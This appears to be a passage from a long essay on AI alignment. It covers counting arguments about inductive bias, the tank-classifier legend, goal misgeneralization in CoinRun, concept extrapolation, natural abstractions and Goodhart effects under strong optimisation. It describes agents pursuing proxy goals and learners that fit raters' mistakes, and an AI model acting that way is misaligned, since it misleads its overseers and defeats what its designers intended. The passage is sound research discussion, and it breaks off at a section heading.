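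Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. By the same reasoning, networks should almost never generalise, because far more functions memorise the training examples and fail elsewhere than generalise correctly. They do the calculation for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the number of functions that get all 992 samples right has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of those functions that would also get over half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do generalise.

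Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training set but below 53% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test set, even though bad solutions were nearby.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) attributes the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. It illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Picking the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and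 drawing the chord through it at a right angle gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The question has no answer until one specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, one can infer little from the number of concepts that accept drawn faces without specifying how training selects a concept.

Commenters on both essays tried to defend some form of counting. One argued that a proper count already favours simplicity. If a rule is a string of instructions of fixed length, a simple rule needs only a few of the symbols and leaves the rest free, so many strings implement it. On this count networks should generalise, and they do. Another reader asked what the counting then added. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost every other guess about the bias would be wrong. A third replied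 that the unwanted generalisations still outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable weighting. The second reader answered that the same argument would rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and the language models that follow instructions in languages their instruction training did not cover. The 2026 essay's author eventually accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how people actually train these systems.

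The critics have the stronger argument about probability, but *Magical Categories* does not depend on the step they attack. Yudkowsky writes there that the machine's inductive bias "may not match what the user has in mind", which is a claim about possibility. The counting argument still shows that the labels alone do not determine which concept the machine learns. A designer who is sure how the machine will classify drawn faces is therefore relying on its inductive bias, and she needs some reason to think this bias will lead it to the concept she intends.

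Belrose and Pope think networks usually generalise as people want, since deep learning would otherwise have no commercial value. But much of their evidence comes from test problems similar to the training problems. The unseen sums, for example, were still sums of four-digit numbers, whereas a drawn face is a new kind of thing for a learner that has seen only photographs of people. They also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that training performance predicts test performance even when the test set looks fairly different from the training set. That helps the designer somewhat, but a network with high average accuracy can still get one unusual kind of case wrong every time.

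Belrose and Pope also respond to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection could not make a frog aim at flies in particular, because a frog that snaps at small black dots catches just as many. They say that there is no hidden fact about what the frog is really aiming at, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This seems right for software that sorts holiday photographs. If it never encounters a molecular smiley face, it doesn't matter how it would classify one. The designer's machine is different because she has told it to bring about smiles, so what it encounters will depend partly on what it makes.

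### The story of the tanks

The most famous example of a learner with an unhelpful bias is the tank classifier from Yudkowsky's draft. As he tells it in *Magical Categories*, researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon tried it on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on held-back photographs is a standard precaution, but it could not expose the problem because those photographs also paired tanks with clouds and empty forest with sun.

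Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, concludes that the usual version is not. He spent years looking for an original source and found versions that contradict one another. In the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, the two rolls of film had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was darker. In other versions, the network distinguishes morning shadows from afternoon ones, or confuses American and Russian tanks instead of tanks and trees. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post, quotes a 1992 version that already calls the story a legend.

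Branwen traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, after hearing about early research on neural networks. Fredkin speculated that the network might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but according to Branwen, the researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. A popular story about a network that mistook snow for wolves has a similar weakness, because the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

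The legend is still useful for showing that whether a network seems to have learned the wrong thing depends on what its user wanted. In his email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky reversed the story and imagined a user who wants to detect cloudy days. She supplies the same photographs with the same labels, uses a slightly different learning algorithm, and finds to her dismay that the network has learned to detect tanks. She would think the network very stupid, although the photographs haven't changed. Because the case is invented, it can't show that real learners pick up the wrong rule.

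### Going right instead of to the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with real learners, using reinforcement learning, the method Hibbard favoured. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation while its goal does not.

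In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding occasions when the red line blocked its way. Whether this is an error depends on what the trainer meant. The reward fitted "yellow thing" and "line" equally well, and the agent was biased towards colour.

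This can happen even when the two rules don't coincide perfectly. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest it opened used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up keys was always worthwhile. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

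In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels largely prevented the error, and more randomisation improved the agent's behaviour further. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that an astronomical number of strange rules would fit the altered levels without amounting to "get the coin", yet the agent learned none of them. As with the sixth label in the small example, a few exceptions were enough because the intended rule was also fairly simple. But the researchers knew which two rules they had to separate. Variety of the wrong kind may also do little. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, varying its position near the corner did not stop the agent from heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

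*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often an agent gets the coin by accident. The standard agent reached it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random reached it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore little evidence that it had partly learned the right goal. The researchers think it did slightly better because it avoided monsters and got stuck less often, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

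They also tried a remedy that does not require anyone to spot the confusion in advance. Their algorithm, ACE, used images from 50 of the new levels, without rewards, to produce two rules that both fitted the training levels but disagreed about the new ones. One rule was to reach the coin, and the other was to reach the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. In another version, a person chose between the rules after seeing one image for each. After further training on the chosen rule, that agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

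The agent improved but still misses more than a quarter of the coins. The paper does not report how an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start would do on the same levels, so it's hard to tell how many of the misses are due to the wrong goal and how many to poor play. ACE was also a proprietary product of Aligned AI, where two of the researchers worked, and the paper does not explain how it works. The same paper mentions the tank classifier as an example of the problem, even though that story had already been debunked.

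### Happy faces

Researchers at Aligned AI call the general task concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one. AXRP's interview with Stuart Armstrong (2022) gives the example of a machine that can recognise hot dogs and then encounters a new combination of sausage and bread.

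The company's HappyFaces benchmark closely resembles the designer's problem. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations, including smiling faces marked SAD. The post suggests that an ordinary classifier might well learn to read the word, because the word is more prominent than the expression, but it does not measure how often this happens. Reading the word would be the right rule if the designer wanted a machine that reads text. An algorithm therefore has to learn both classifiers, one for words and one for expressions, and a person can say afterwards which was wanted.

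The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which the word and the face conflict. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, averaged over both classifiers, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 0.75 is easy to reach. For example, two classifiers that both read only the word, and read it perfectly, would score 0.75 by getting every word and half the expressions right.

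Under the post, someone planning a competition asked how to stop entrants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The answer was that entrants should agree not to, since they would be relying on their own knowledge of which features mattered. Another commenter thought that anyone buying a safety product would want it to contain such knowledge. Both positions are reasonable, but the benchmark is limited because entrants already know from its rules that there are exactly two features to find. A designer with thousands of ordinary photographs of smiles does not know how many rules fit them, and may not recognise the important ones until something goes wrong.

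Aligned AI compared its method with an algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023). That algorithm also learns several rules that fit the training data but give different answers on new inputs, then picks one using extra information such as a few labels. It works best when the two features are independent in the unlabelled pictures, which on HappyFaces means a mix rate of around 50%. *Agree to Disagree*, which presents a similar method, acknowledges that training data alone cannot always show whether a feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

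These methods still depend on inductive bias. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that, in tests on standard image collections, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Generating more rules did not solve the problem. The learner's bias affects which rules it generates, and a person can't choose the intended rule if it is not among them.

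Later work gives much the same diagnosis. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe the correct generalisation as "fundamentally underspecified" when a misleading feature coincides with the intended one throughout training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on many such misleading cues helps a model handle unfamiliar ones. The experiment used two fairly small models that process both pictures and text, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). As the researchers raised the share of misleading examples in the extra training, both models became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of misleading cue but less accurate on ordinary pictures. The paper suggests that the models may have been relying on shortcuts again. Perhaps they had learned to discount an obvious cue even when it was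 right.

### Cases the labellers never considered

Asking a person which rule was intended works only if the person knows. The designer has a firm opinion about drawn faces but never put it into the labels. Yudkowsky's example of Terri Schiavo and the photographs from ancient Greece is harder, because the labellers had no opinion about a case like hers.

In those photographs, a body that breathed nearly always belonged to someone who could think and feel, or who might do so again. The labels "living" and "dead" therefore could not show whether breathing or the capacity to think and feel mattered, much as the reward in CoinRun could not separate the coin from the wall. Schiavo still breathed but could not think or feel and would not do so again, but nobody could have settled whether she counted as living by showing the Greek labellers two pictures and asking which rule they had meant.

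Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against a machine that learns only from labelled photographs. The Greeks also left laws, plays and philosophical arguments about death and duty, and a learner that had read them would have more evidence. The Americans who argued over Schiavo had learned what "alive" and "murder" mean mostly from ordinary cases, yet they formed judgements about her. Yudkowsky could answer that they drew on other values to reason about a new situation, and that a machine would need those values too. Their judgements also conflicted, so it isn't clear which ones a machine should reproduce.

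Even the original labels may not be final. In the same 2006 email, Yudkowsky says he might have labelled the training examples differently if he had known more or thought faster. He concludes in *Magical Categories* that solving the problem means going beyond both human-labelled examples and written definitions. For questions like Schiavo's, this conclusion seems justified, at least if the labels are the machine's only source. Drawn faces support it less, because the designer knew what she thought of them as soon as her colleague described one, and she could easily have added them to the training set.

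## Would a more capable learner arrive at human concepts?

The designer's labels do not single out her concept of a smile, but she might hope that an intelligent enough machine would find it anyway. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued something close to this in 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*. He agreed that nobody should build a machine to maximise happy faces, since that goal is too shallow to capture what its designers want. But he thought that intelligence requires "reliable deep abstractions", concepts that capture the regularities behind many observations, and that a superintelligence would have very good ones. He wrote that it is "not that stupid" and would not confuse smiling faces with happy people, though it might still make drawn faces if someone gave it the goal of maximising happy faces.

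Legg blamed the failure in the tank story on the training photographs, which were few and had one obvious bias. A superintelligence would take in vast amounts of information from many sources, so he expected it to form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, concepts that people struggle to define. Engineers could then open up its "brain", find those models and make them its goals, and he suspected this would not be very hard. Hibbard had wanted to work in the reverse order, training a recognizer of happiness first and building the intelligent machine around it.

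Yudkowsky answered that no single abstraction is the right one for a given example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and a resource in the human economy. A learner could have all three concepts, each of them deep and reliable, and still not know from a photograph of an apple marked "yes" which one the user meant. He also brought up the smile of someone whose face is half burned away. A superintelligence would know that both this smile and a molecular smiley face were unusual, but knowing this would not determine whether either is a positive case. Legg admitted he wasn't sure about the burned face himself.

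Yudkowsky added that Legg's point, if true, counted against Hibbard, because a machine that never confused the two would keep pursuing the smiles that earned its reward.

### Poison, hemlock and the locked safe

Legg replied that categories exist in the world in some sense, because the world has structure. He had formed something like the concept of a solid object before he knew any words for it. He thought a generally intelligent agent should notice such regularities even when it has no use for them yet, since its goals or surroundings may change.

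Yudkowsky agreed that some structure helps with prediction whatever one's goals are. But he thought that other structure matters only for making decisions, and that a boundary drawn for a decision can cut across the boundaries that predict best. He used poisons as an example. Someone sorting substances by their own properties would not group all the poisons together, because what makes them poisons is their effect on a complicated machine, the human body. He granted that "poison" is still a predictive category, since experiments can test where its boundary lies. He suggested that morality is also a complicated machine, and that nobody can find the boundary of "right" without referring to it.

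Legg thought the hemlock example supported his own position. He had never seen hemlock, but he knew it was poisonous because people keep telling the story of Socrates's death. If he could learn this from what people say, a superintelligence could surely learn what they consider right and wrong, including how their views differ between cultures. He later wrote that moral talk is everywhere, in soap operas, politics and a friend's phone call about a break-up, and that one can't explain much of what people do without understanding it.

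Yudkowsky did not deny that the machine would predict people's moral reactions accurately, but he argued that a category built to predict approval would have the wrong boundary. People react well to cocaine, and to a flawed argument when they have missed the flaw. A machine whose only goal is to predict or manipulate people should group these with everything else that wins their approval. To separate them, it would have to work out what people would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. He compared this with predicting the behavior of Bob, who believes that a safe he can't open contains a diamond. Bob's belief helps to predict what he will do, but the safe's real contents make no difference to the prediction as long as he never sees them.

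That last condition matters because people sometimes check the facts, realise that an argument has fooled them, or regret something they once approved of. A machine could predict their behaviour over the next few minutes without knowing what they would think on reflection, but it could hardly do so over fifty years. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that an unfriendly machine has no reason to think about moral progress unless it happens soon enough to matter before the machine wipes us out. He also thought that the step from an accurate model of human moral reasoning to an idealised one might be fairly short, and that programmers could perhaps take it themselves.

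By the end, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Legg said he was claiming only that current human morality would be a natural category for a machine surrounded by humans. That is nearly enough to cover drawn faces, because people reject them as signs of happiness at a glance, without learning new facts or reflecting for a thousand years. Any good model of people would therefore include that rejection.

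### Information that matters far away

Legg and Yudkowsky both relied on intuition about which concepts a good predictor would find. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to treat the question mathematically. In a set of slides, he describes abstraction as summarising the information from one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". His natural abstraction hypothesis, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that these summaries are much smaller than the systems they summarise, that they are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

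*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) explains the reasoning with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise washes out such small effects before they reach it. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and they would also affect a dog, a bird or a person trying to catch the cat. Creatures with different goals therefore have reason to draw on the same few facts and ignore the rest, though they need not all keep the same ones. One observer of a spinning gear might track its speed and another its temperature, but no observer tracks the jiggling of one particular atom inside it.

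A learner could track the gear's speed, its temperature, or a mixture of the two, say 0.7 times the speed plus 0.3 times the temperature, and changing the proportions slightly gives endlessly many slightly different concepts. If real learners spread themselves over this whole range, they would rarely agree exactly, so the hypothesis also includes the claim that minds settle on a roughly discrete set of abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention the researcher Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be much use in aligning AI. The designer's problem looks like a case of this, because "smile", "what people call a smile" and "what a camera records when someone smiles" are similar concepts, and a good predictor of people and cameras might use all of them.

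### When one mind can translate another's concepts

The most precise result so far concerns translation between agents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, or "latents". Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that knowing the value of his is enough to work out the value of hers.

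Take two small patches, X1 and X2, from a photograph of a red bicycle. Alice's latent, L, is the bicycle's colour. It has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: L accounts for everything the patches have in common. Once someone knows L, seeing one patch tells them nothing more about the other, so P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).
- Redundancy: either patch is enough to determine L, so L = f(X1) = g(X2) for some functions f and g.

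Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk carry no information about those in the other.

Bob's latent only has to satisfy mediation, so it may be much more cluttered than Alice's. He might keep track of the colour and also every scratch on the first patch. But his latent must capture whatever the two patches have in common, including the colour, so the colour must be recoverable from it. The converse can also be proved. Bob could use either patch itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, each patch must determine it separately, which is the redundancy condition. So within this set-up, natural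 latents are the only ones for which translation is guaranteed.

Real concepts rarely fit such conditions exactly, but the theorem tolerates small errors. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Before she starts, every bias is equally likely. The more common side is usually the same in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the other, compared with a full bit for someone who has seen no flips. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always name the more common side.

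The theorem does not guarantee that natural latents exist, and for many sets of observations they don't. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2. It shows only that someone could in principle recover Alice's concept from Bob's, not that Bob thinks in terms of her concept or cares about it.

Hibbard's machine was to learn happiness from signs such as people's faces and voices. Happy people tend to smile and sound cheerful, but so do tired shop assistants when they serve customers. An observer can read the mood a person displays from either the face or the voice, and that displayed mood explains why the two match. In this simplified case, displayed happiness is close to being a natural latent, but felt happiness is not, because neither sign is enough to determine it. If the observations also included how the assistants behave after the shop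 closes, a learner would have more need for a concept of felt happiness. Which concepts are natural therefore depends partly on what the learner observes, which gives some support to Legg's emphasis on a wide range of sources.

### Do existing learners agree?

Wentworth and Lorell think agreement between minds is already the default in practice. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had mostly worked out the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. Researchers can also merge parts of different networks with some success, which suggests the networks represent things in similar ways.

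For this last point they also cite Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that different networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. Its name alludes to Plato's theory that behind the many imperfect dogs and houses we see there is an ideal form of each. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists the hypothesis among the outputs of this line of research, and estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

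Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence on networks more mixed. Networks that process images often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues (2014) also found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on small problems in abstract algebra. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same sequence.

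Another study that Chan, Lang and Jenner cite bears more directly on drawn faces. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) compared separate training runs of BERT, a Google language model, and found that they generalised differently to new tasks. A designer who tested one copy on unfamiliar cases would therefore learn less about the next copy than she thought. BERT is small and old by current standards, and larger models may be more consistent, but the result shows that learners with nearly everything in common can still disagree on cases outside their training.

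Similar representations are also easy to overinterpret. One way to compare two networks is to list, for each picture, the other pictures each network treats as most similar to it, and count how many appear on both lists. A high count is evidence that the networks discriminate between pictures in similar ways, but they could agree perfectly on this measure and still classify the pictures differently. Similarly, two decorators might lay out the same paint cards in the same order from blue to green and disagree about where blue ends.

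*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked more directly at where models draw boundaries between categories. It trained classifiers to answer yes/no questions about language using the internal representations of two models, BERT and ELMo. Each classifier had to sort its cases into subclasses to reach an answer, but the subclasses were not specified in advance. Some matched familiar human categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others reflected distinctions that the standard human categories leave out, such as one between large and small numbers. That distinction may be reasonable for a model of text, since people write about 7 and 4,000,000 in different ways. The results show that a learner can share many of our concepts and still make distinctions we had not thought to make.

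BERT learned from human-written text, so its agreement with people may come from copying rather than from the structure of the world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is better evidence for the hypothesis because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that it still acquired concepts that human players use. Animals provide some evidence too, since fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, though only some species arrange these cells in a pinwheel pattern. These cases suggest that different learners converge on concepts that are useful for chess or for seeing edges. They are much weaker evidence about moral concepts, for which nobody has a learner that is both capable and free of human influence.

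A designer may only need her machine to copy human concepts. If it learns about smiles from billions of human-made sentences and pictures, it will probably pick up much of what people mean by "smile", whether or not an alien would arrive at the same concept. But that success would come from the human data rather than from intelligence as such.

### The deep-learning defence of Hibbard

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considered it naive to hope that a programmer could get all the behaviour she wanted by showing a neural network some examples of a simple word such as "good". To ridicule this hope, he asked why nobody programmed a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Researchers have since done something very similar. One of the networks behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved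 by playing against itself. Without using search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source Go programs at the time.

Years later, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out the chess example but said it did not affect the argument. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, disagreed. He thought the "simple little words" had turned out to work, and that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias because he relied on counting the possible concepts. He also said that a present-day language model answers correctly about tiny smiley faces.

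Some readers did not find this surprising. One said Yudkowsky would have predicted the model's answer, because training had pushed it to produce answers that human raters score highly. Another objected that "answers people score highly" is a complicated category shaped by human values, so by the essay's logic the model should have learned a distorted version of it and gone wrong in unfamiliar situations. A third replied that working out what people will like is a matter of capability, which Yudkowsky never doubted a superintelligence would have, and that the hard part had always been getting a machine to aim at the right thing.

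The objector seems to have the better reading of the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky wrote there that the real problem is "one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training set can fully specify. If networks learn those boundaries from examples better than he expected, this part of the problem is easier than he thought. But chess and Go are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The rules determine exactly who has won every finished game, including games unlike any in the training set, so a network learning to win never has to guess what its designers would count as a win.

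Hibbard's later defenders also object to the common reply that a superintelligence will know what people want but won't care. Hibbard's plan did not rely on its caring, since the recognizer of happiness was to come first and supply the goals. On this view, the plan depends on whether a learner of modest ability can acquire a good enough concept of happiness in time, and deep learning has made that more plausible than it was in 2001. Not all of these defenders think the plan would have worked. Some say only that the objection about drawn faces does not refute it, because that objection depends on beliefs about inductive bias that are hard to test.

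Critics answer that some concepts are much harder to learn than others. They expect a network to learn "car" robustly, but people's own concept of happiness is unsettled and depends on everything else they believe and care about. A defender can reply that people can predict what will make someone else happy without a definition, by imagining themselves in that person's place.

Mistakes in the labels can also lead a learner away from the human concept. Suppose raters watch each video for fifteen seconds and mark whether the people in it are happy, and actors sometimes fool them. A learner trained to match the labels as closely as possible should learn "looks happy to someone who watches for fifteen seconds", because that concept also predicts the raters' mistakes. More capability could make this problem worse. A weak learner might miss the pattern in the mistakes and settle for something close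 to "happy", while a stronger one could learn what fools the raters. However, a bias towards simple concepts might lead even a strong learner to treat the mistakes as noise, and the designer could have experts check some of the labels more carefully.

### Trees and happiness

All this suggests a division between concepts like "tree", which any good predictor would need, and concepts like "good", whose boundaries depend on human values. RobbBB, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, defended such a division. He wrote that iron is easy to define because it is a common pattern in nature, while the things people care about come from a long and accidental evolutionary history. The reader he was arguing with objected that an AI would not need every dictionary built into it before it could learn a language, and asked why ethics should be an exception.

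The evidence above suggests that different learners would share the core of the concept "tree", because it is useful for prediction. A learner that knows something is a tree can expect roots, bark and slow growth, and the concept is useful to anything that has to find its way through a landscape. But predictive usefulness leaves part of the concept's boundary open. A designer who asked for as many trees as possible might get a plain covered in plastic Christmas trees. Whether she should be satisfied depends on whether she wanted timber, shade or decoration, and better knowledge of forests would not answer that.

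"Happy" also has a predictive core, as Legg said. Happy people sleep, work and treat their friends differently from miserable ones, and a machine that ignored this would predict their behavior badly. A drawn face has no behavior to predict, so a learner with wide experience of people has good reason to classify it very differently from them. The drawn face is therefore a poor example of a boundary that only human values could set. Better examples are a person kept content by a drug, or one whose happiness rests on a lie that nobody will ever expose. A superintelligence could predict in detail how both will behave, and what others will say about them, without finding anything that settles whether they are happy in the way the designer wanted.

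A more capable learner is more likely to have the designer's concept among its own, but it will also have more similar concepts, and her labels may fit several of them. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had a small version of this problem. Whether the designer notices which concept her machine has attached to the word "happy" depends on how often the machine meets cases that fit one of these concepts but not another. A machine that is trying to produce as much happiness as possible may seek out such cases.

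## What happens when an optimiser looks for the strongest example of a concept?

A machine built to produce smiles will search for whatever its classifier scores highest, whether or not the score is right. Suppose the classifier badly overrates one possibility in a million. The designer could test it on thousands of photographs without finding a mistake. A search through a billion possibilities will cover about a thousand mistakes, and if any of them scores higher than every real smile, the search will return a mistake.

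### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagined a device called the Outcome Pump that performs such a search without thinking. It contains a tiny time machine that can reset time, and its user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If that probability is 99% when a fair coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the user will see tails in 99 tosses out of 100.

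In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns, so he holds up a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button and is set to make users very unlikely to press it, and a burning beam flattens him before he can reach it. If he forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

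Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds safe because of the same blind spot that misled the biologists about foxes. He argues that forbidding bad plans one by one would eventually mean judging every possible future, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in May 2024, he says the story is about how much one would have to get a machine to value, and that he never meant it to show what a machine could not understand.

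The wording of the user's wish makes the outcome worse. The pump changes the odds of futures that might have happened anyway. If he had asked only for his mother to be outside within ten minutes, the pump would have chosen among the ways of getting her out roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. With a fire engine round the corner, that would usually have meant a rescue. His actual wish rewarded every extra metre of distance, so an explosion scored well enough to outweigh its rarity. Yudkowsky could answer that in a bad enough fire, falling from a window may be the most likely way out.

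### The best of a million

Suppose an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of a million options, where each score is the option's true value plus an error. Values and errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so they spread √2 times as widely as the true values, and the highest score averages about 6.9. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The chosen option therefore has an expected true value of about 3.4, while the best true value among the million averages about 4.9.

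| Options searched | Best true value available | Highest score | True value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The chosen option's score is twice its actual value, and the gap between the best option and the chosen one widens as the search grows. But the chosen option also keeps getting better. Its value of 3.4 is higher than that of all but about 300 of the million options. Noisier scores lower this value without changing the pattern. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, the chosen option would still have a value of about 2.2.

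In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theorists often compare a machine only with the best it could have done, which fails to separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. They propose two other comparisons. The baseline value is the value of what would have happened without the machine. The orthogonal value is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, and is typically far worse. A robot that knocks over a vase falls a little below the baseline, while a catastrophe falls a long way towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline value is 0 in the example above, a machine that achieves 3.4 has done a lot of good.

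If only the errors change, so that for any x above 1 the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², then one option in a hundred has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 1,000. The largest error among a million options will typically be around a thousand, while the true values still run from about −5 to 5. The machine almost always picks the option with the largest error. Because that error is unrelated to the option's true value, the expected true value is about 0, the same as for an option picked at random. With only ten options, the largest error would usually be about 4 and true value would still have some influence on the choice, so a longer search eventually makes the result worse.

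Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of both results for a process that accepts only options scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the accepted options end up no better than average. If the errors' tails shrink fast enough and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the accepted options grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

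"Catastrophic" means something milder here than it does to Marklund and colleagues, since ending up with an average option is a disaster only if the average option is terrible. The average is passable when a chatbot chooses among its own typical replies, but presumably a lifeless jumble when a machine chooses among arrangements of matter. The second case is central to what Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may agree with the true one over familiar cases, but an extreme search covers a much larger space where they no longer agree, and the option it selects is then worth about as much as a random point in that space.

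Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that people's values differ slightly too, so the argument would seem to condemn a future run by anybody but oneself. Most people would not accept that conclusion, which suggests that some differences in values are harmless even under heavy optimisation, though nobody has tested a human's values at that scale.

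The available measurements mostly suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 passages written by a small chatbot, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains, and the chatbot would practically never have written those strings itself. But the researchers measured the tails of the scores and can only infer the tails of the errors from them. Their threshold theorems also assume that error is independent of value, which they think is probably false in practice. It is clearly false for the drawn face, where the classifier's error is large because there is no happy person.

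### Pictures that maximise a classifier

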